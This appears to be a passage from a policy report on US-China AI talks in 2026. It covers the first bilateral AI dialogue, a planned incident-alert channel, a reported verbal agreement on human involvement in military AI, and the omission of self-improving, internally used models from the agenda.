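The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about any of these checks. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced further exchanges on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

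Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also be able to alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

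Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a broader remark by Xi that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also haven't defined human involvement, which an autonomy cap would need to define too.

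Neither government's public description of the agenda mentions self-improvement. It could come up under "risks" or human judgement, but testing models before release would miss a model that a laboratory used only internally. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese-language opinion article, Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next consider what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a step towards common rules, but it would also leave out models that are never released.

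The US and China scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN. It isn't clear whether the meeting took place or what it achieved. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting remote access to computing power, UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批* reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
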